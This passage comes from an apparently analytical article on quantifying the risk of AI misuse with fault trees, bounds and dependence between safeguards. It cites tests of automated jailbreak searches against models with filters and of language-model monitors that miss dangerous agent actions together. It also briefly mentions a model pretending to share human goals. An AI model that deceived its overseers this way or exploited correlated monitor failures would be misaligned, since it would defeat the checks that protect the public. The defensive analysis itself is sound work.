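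The example has three minimal path sets. Harm is impossible if R and C hold, if R and F hold, or if C and V hold. The safeguards hold with probabilities of 0.1 for R, 0.5 for C, 0.6 for V and 0.2 for F, which gives:

| Path set | Probability that both safeguards hold |
|---|---|
| R and C | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| R and F | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| C and V | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

The path set probabilities sum to 0.37, which gives a probability of harm of 0.63. This is 6 percent below the exact value of 0.67, whereas the sum of the cut set probabilities was 81 percent too high. Both sums double-count cases where several sets hold at once, which happens often with cut sets but seldom with path sets. On average, 1.81 cut sets hold in a harmful campaign, compared with 1.12 path sets when no harm occurs.

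The argument behind the min-cut upper bound also works for path sets. Harm occurs only if every path set has at least one failed safeguard. Treating the path sets as independent gives

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.652

In a coherent tree with independent basic events, this product can't be higher than the true probability of harm. Path sets that share safeguards tend to break down together, and the product leaves out that tendency. The probability of harm must therefore lie between 0.652 and the min-cut upper bound of 0.789, and an analyst can establish this without any exact calculation. Which of the two bounds is closer depends on how often the safeguards fail:

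| Failure probabilities | Lower bound from path sets | Exact | Upper bound from cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All set to 0.95 | 0.9925 | 0.9928 | 0.9991 |
| Original | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.789 |
| Halved | 0.157 | 0.235 | 0.273 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.0019 | 0.0116 | 0.0121 |
| Divided by 100 | 0.000002 | 0.000120 | 0.000121 |

In the last row, the lower bound is almost sixty times too low, and the plain sum over path sets would give a probability of harm of −1.96. Path sets work well for safeguards that usually fail but poorly for well-maintained pumps.

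The two bounds are enough for some decisions. If the company will launch only when the probability of harm is below 0.6, the lower bound of 0.652 rules the product out. If the limit is 0.7, it falls between the bounds and the company needs the exact value.

In the earlier choice between better vetting and better screening, the path-set bound correctly ranks vetting first, as the exact calculation does, whereas both cut-set approximations ranked screening first. Halving the failure probability of screening lowers the path-set bound from 0.652 to 0.625, and halving that of vetting lowers it to 0.559. The bounds do not prove that vetting is better, because the ranges for the true value overlap. They run from 0.625 to 0.718 with better screening and from 0.559 to 0.729 with better vetting.

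The hard part of this method is finding the path sets, which can far outnumber the cut sets. With 20 separate routes to harm and two safeguards on each, there are only 20 cut sets. But preventing harm requires one working safeguard on every route, and there are 2²⁰ ways to choose them, so the analyst would have to list more than a million path sets.

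## Does exact arithmetic help when safeguards fail together and the inputs are guesses?

A binary decision diagram (BDD) gives 0.67 for the four-safeguard example. The arithmetic is exact, but it uses the analyst's four failure probabilities and assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The answer will be wrong if a probability is wrong or if two safeguards share a cause of failure. Both problems are likely with AI safeguards. Companies rarely know the failure probabilities, and someone who can talk a model out of its refusals may also be good at getting past a classifier.

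### How much dependence can matter

Independence matters most at the AND gates. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives the general rule of multiplying the probability of one event by the probability of the other given the first. For RC, the analyst therefore needs C's failure rate in the campaigns where R has failed, which is harder to measure than C's overall failure rate.

Even without that number, the separate failure probabilities limit the joint one. In 1,000 campaigns, R fails 900 times and C fails 500 times, so they can't both fail more than 500 times. They must both fail at least 400 times, because R holds in only 100 campaigns and at most 100 of C's failures can fall in those. The same reasoning gives these limits for other pairs:

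| Pair | Lowest joint probability | If independent | Highest joint probability | Highest divided by independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R 0.9 and C 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.11 |
| R 0.9 and V 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 1.11 |
| F 0.8 and C 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| R 0.009 and C 0.005 | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.005 | 111 |

The last column is one divided by the larger of the two failure probabilities. If a safeguard fails nine times out of ten, its failures coincide with most failures of any other safeguard even when the two are independent, so dependence can't add many more. In absolute terms, dependence can add more when failures are likely, raising the joint probability of R and C by up to 0.05 in the first row but only 0.005 in the last. But a company that relied on the last row's 0.000045 could have an estimate that is too low by two orders of magnitude.

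The factor of 111 is an upper limit, and a realistic common cause may raise the joint probability by much less. Suppose one misuser in a thousand has a method that always beats both safeguards, while R and C fail independently for everyone else and their average failure probabilities across all misusers stay the same. With the small probabilities, the joint probability rises from 0.000045 to about 0.00103, or 23 times the independent value. With the original probabilities, it rises from 0.45 to 0.45005.

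The same degree of correlation also has very different effects. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the probability that two safeguards with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ both fail as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the failures and is zero if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.2, the joint probability of R and C rises from 0.45 to 0.48. If both failure probabilities are a hundred times smaller, it rises from 0.000045 to 0.00138, which is 31 times higher.

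Dependence can change the probability of total failure more when a misuser must beat many safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001 if they are independent and 0.1 if they always fail together, which is a billion times higher. With ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.9, the two figures are 0.35 and 0.9. Dependence then raises the probability by a factor of at most 2.6, which is much smaller than a billion but still more than the 11 percent increase that was possible for R and C.

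An analyst who knows the four safeguards' failure probabilities but nothing about their dependence can still conclude that the probability of harm for the whole tree is between 0.4 and 0.9. It is at least 0.4 because R and C must fail together at least that often, and at most 0.9 because every route to harm requires C or V to fail, and their failure probabilities add up to 0.9. Both limits are attainable. If all four failure probabilities are a hundred times smaller, the limits are 0 and 0.009, and the upper limit is 75 times the value under independence.

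### When some misusers are more skilled than others

An analyst who suspects a common cause can put it in the tree as a parent event, meaning an event that changes the probabilities of several others. Suppose half of the misusers are skilled. The refusal training and the classifier fail more often against them, while vetting and screening work equally well against everyone. These probabilities are again invented, and their averages match the original example:

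| | Skilled misusers | Unskilled misusers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R fails | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C fails | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| V fails | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| F fails | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R and C both fail | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Harm | 0.94 | 0.384 | 0.662 |

In a BDD, skill becomes a node at the top, with a copy of the old graph under each branch. Each copy has its own failure probabilities, and the safeguards fail independently within it. The calculation is as exact as before and takes about twice as long.

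R and C now fail together almost as often as their averages allow, 0.49 compared with a maximum of 0.5. Yet the average probability of harm barely changes and even falls slightly, from 0.670 to 0.662. The exact formula for the tree explains this. If V and F are independent of the other two safeguards, it simplifies to

P(top) = 0.76 − 0.2 × P(R and C both fail)

When R and C fail together more often, each fails alone less often. A failure of R alone is enough for a misuser who gets past vetting, and a failure of C alone is enough for one who gets harmful data past the screening. V and F fail so often that having fewer lone failures lowers the probability of harm slightly more than having more joint failures raises it. If all the failure probabilities were a hundred times smaller, R or C failing alone would rarely lead to harm, and almost the full probability of R and C failing together would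 be added to the probability of harm. The probability of harm could then reach 42 times its value under independence.

Skill could also affect the other two safeguards. Suppose V fails with probability 0.7 against skilled misusers and 0.1 against the rest, and F fails with probability 1.0 against skilled misusers and 0.6 against the rest. Their average failure probabilities are still 0.4 and 0.8. The probability of harm is then 0.97 for skilled misusers and 0.164 for the others, or 0.567 on average. Assuming independence would overstate this average by 18 percent, because skilled misusers can get through by several routes at once but need only one, while the others often have none. Dependence therefore tends to raise the risk when it links safeguards on the same route and to lower it when it links different routes.

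The average also hides a large difference between skilled and unskilled misusers. In the first case, where skill affects only R and C, a skilled misuser succeeds with probability 0.94 and an unskilled one with probability 0.384. Halving the failure probability of vetting would lower the average from 0.662 to 0.58, the same value as in the calculation without skill. But it would lower the probability only to 0.92 for skilled misusers, compared with 0.24 for unskilled ones. Nearly 90 percent of the benefit would come from stopping unskilled misusers. If skilled misusers could do far more damage with the model's help, judging better vetting by the average would overstate its value.

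### Whether AI safeguards fail together in tests

There is little direct evidence, and it differs by type of safeguard. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested programs that check the actions of an AI agent, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One of them compares the text of the action with 174 patterns. The others are language models that judge whether the action is dangerous. On 560 actions that should have been stopped, two pairs of these programs had the following results:

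| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two language models both missed an action almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. When one missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Combining models from different companies helped little. An analyst who adds a second language-model classifier to a fault tree therefore shouldn't multiply the two failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

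The result for text patterns is more encouraging but less certain. Only seven actions were missed by both the patterns and the language model, and Yang concludes that the data do not establish independence. The actions also came from fixed collections, so nobody was searching for one that would get past both checks. Independence also helps little if a safeguard is weak. The patterns missed 53 percent of the actions in a cloud-computing collection that they did not target, so even an independent pattern check would still let through about half of what the other safeguard missed.

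Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards that were more likely to fail. They tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight models, using automated searches for prompts that would get the models to answer 100 harmful requests. With no safeguard, the search succeeded on 74 percent of the requests against the first model, Vicuna-7B. One safeguard, a separate model that checks prompts and answers, reduced this to 3 percent. With each of the other six, the search still succeeded on 65 to 75 percent.

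The failures of those six safeguards looked strongly dependent, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 across the fifteen pairs. But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same search repeatedly against the model with no safeguards, and the results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Much of the apparent dependence therefore came from the requests, some of which were easier to get answered whatever safeguard was in place. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71 percent of the association, but only 34 percent on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily. Request difficulty is therefore another plausible parent event, though it does not explain all of the dependence.

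One pair had a correlation of exactly 1 when the researchers tried both safeguards on the same 800 prompts, because neither safeguard blocked any of them. Both passed on the model's own answer every time, so both failed whenever that answer was harmful. A high correlation can therefore mean that two safeguards do nothing, which an analyst can check by trying the same prompts on the unprotected model.

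The definition of failure also affects how dependent the safeguards appear. With the six weaker safeguards combined, the search succeeded on 57 percent of requests. Multiplying its success rates against each one alone, as if they failed independently, gives only about 14 percent. Each of those rates already reflects the requests that the model would not have answered even without a safeguard, so the product counts the model's own resistance six times. The success rate without safeguards was 0.74. Dividing each rate by 0.74, capping the results at one, and multiplying them gives 0.84. The predicted success rate for the combination is then 0.74 × 0.84 = 0.62, close to the measured 0.57. This comparison is rough because the searches against protected models had more attempts than the search against the unprotected one. It still suggests that much of the dependence disappears under the definition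 used earlier for R, which counts only failures to stop an attack that would otherwise succeed.

Testing safeguards one at a time can mislead even an analyst who doesn't assume independence. On 47 percent of the requests, all six weaker safeguards failed when tested separately, but the combined system failed on 57 percent. Safeguards change what the others process, so a company should also test attacks on the complete system.

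The evidence that training methods would fail together rests on judgment. Dung and Mai list seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share human goals. They judge that five of the seven conditions each threaten the same three relatively cheap methods: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and they did not measure how often any method fails. If they are right, an analyst who entered the failures of these three methods as independent basic events under an AND gate would greatly overstate the protection.

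### How published AI risk models combine probabilities

The research organisation SaferAI has produced the most detailed quantitative models that bear on the question. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimate yearly damage from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

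An attack in these models succeeds only if every step does, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The researchers multiply the probabilities of the steps, but they ask experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This partly accounts for differences in attackers' skill. Suppose half of the attackers succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Multiplying the average probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. But an attacker who has succeeded at one step is probably skilled, so the probability of succeeding at the next is 0.82, and the product becomes 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.336. The true value is 0.365, which the method would give if experts assumed that all the earlier steps had succeeded, not just the previous one.

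Murray and colleagues use the exact OR formula for independent events, not the rare-event approximation, for steps that an attacker can complete in more than one way. They have a separate rule for when the attacker can try only one of the methods.

They connect all these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that lead into it. They calculate the results by Monte Carlo simulation. In each simulated case, all the estimates come from the same expert, so if that expert considers attackers highly capable, the estimates reflect this at every step.

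These models contain no failure probabilities for refusal training or classifiers because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past the safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. In the four-safeguard example, their models would start from the top event of the fault tree. They also considered attack trees, the counterpart of fault trees in computer security, but rejected them because a tree for one network would not represent the variety of real targets, data for individual networks are scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many probabilities.

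*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of harms with a spreadsheet tool. Assessors write scenarios, divide each into steps, and choose a likelihood and a severity from coarse bands. They can use event trees to work forward from an AI system's abilities and fault trees to work backward from a harm. The tool then combines the estimates in a report card. For pathways that depend on each other, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which can directly represent a common cause such as the misuser's skill.

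Other work discusses fault trees without calculating one. The glossary of *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines minimal cut sets and calls them "critical targets for prioritization". No published AI risk model seems to add up cut-set probabilities, though one may exist. The large errors from adding them are therefore a danger for analysts who borrow the method from nuclear risk analysis, not a known mistake in existing AI risk estimates.

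### Do rough inputs make the arithmetic irrelevant?

Nuclear analysts could ignore the small error from summing probabilities because the uncertainty in their failure rates was much larger. The failure probabilities of AI safeguards are at least as uncertain, so someone might argue that exact arithmetic is pointless for them.

The argument depends on which error is larger. The table changes one failure probability at a time and leaves the other three at their original values:

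| Changed failure probability | Exact | Min-cut upper bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| R = 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.29 |
| C = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| C = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.89 |

Exact arithmetic helps even when the failure rate of refusal training is known only roughly. A company that knows only that its refusal training fails between 70 and 99 percent of the time can still place the probability of harm between 0.61 and 0.70. In the original example, the rare-event approximation is too high by 0.54, about six times the width of that range.

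The effect is much stronger for the output classifier. If C could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the exact probability of harm could range from 0.42 to 0.92. That range is about as wide as the sum's error and about four times the min-cut upper bound's 0.12 error in the original example. A company in this position would learn more by testing its classifier than by replacing the min-cut bound with a BDD.

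However, uncertain inputs and a bad formula cause different kinds of error. If every value of C from 0.1 to 0.9 is equally likely, the exact results average 0.67, so the uncertainty doesn't bias the estimate up or down. The sum is always too high, by 0.11 when C is 0.1 and by 0.97 when C is 0.9. Because the error varies with C, an analyst who doesn't know C can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

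The sum can also lead to a bad decision even when the inputs are guesses. In the earlier choice between halving the failure probability of vetting and halving that of screening, vetting is the better choice according to the exact calculation if C is below about 0.82, but according to the sum only if C is below 0.45. Between those values, a company that followed the sum would choose the wrong improvement. If C is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of this mistake is 46 percent. If the company's other three estimates are right, exact arithmetic lets it choose vetting knowing only that its classifier fails less than about 80 percent of the time.

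The exact method does not help when the estimates are very rough. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, partly because a single number for an unprecedented event would imply precision that nobody has. A band from 0.1 to 1 would contain all four failure probabilities in the example. If that were all the company knew, the probability of harm could be anything from 0.028 to 1, and a BDD could not narrow that range.

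The objection is also stronger when the aim is to estimate total damage. Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. When they compared human experts with a language model playing the part of experts for one type of ransomware attack, the estimates of how much AI would increase the damage could differ by more than a factor of ten, which is much larger than the sum's factor of 1.8.

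A fault tree may also have the wrong structure. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, experts on catastrophic AI risks often dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Exact arithmetic can't make up for a missing route. If the tree left out RV, a BDD would give 0.49 instead of 0.67. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately give up detail to cover more kinds of harm, because they think a mediocre answer to the right question is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. A company with a few safeguards can both calculate the tree exactly and look for missing routes, because the calculation takes negligible time compared with the search.
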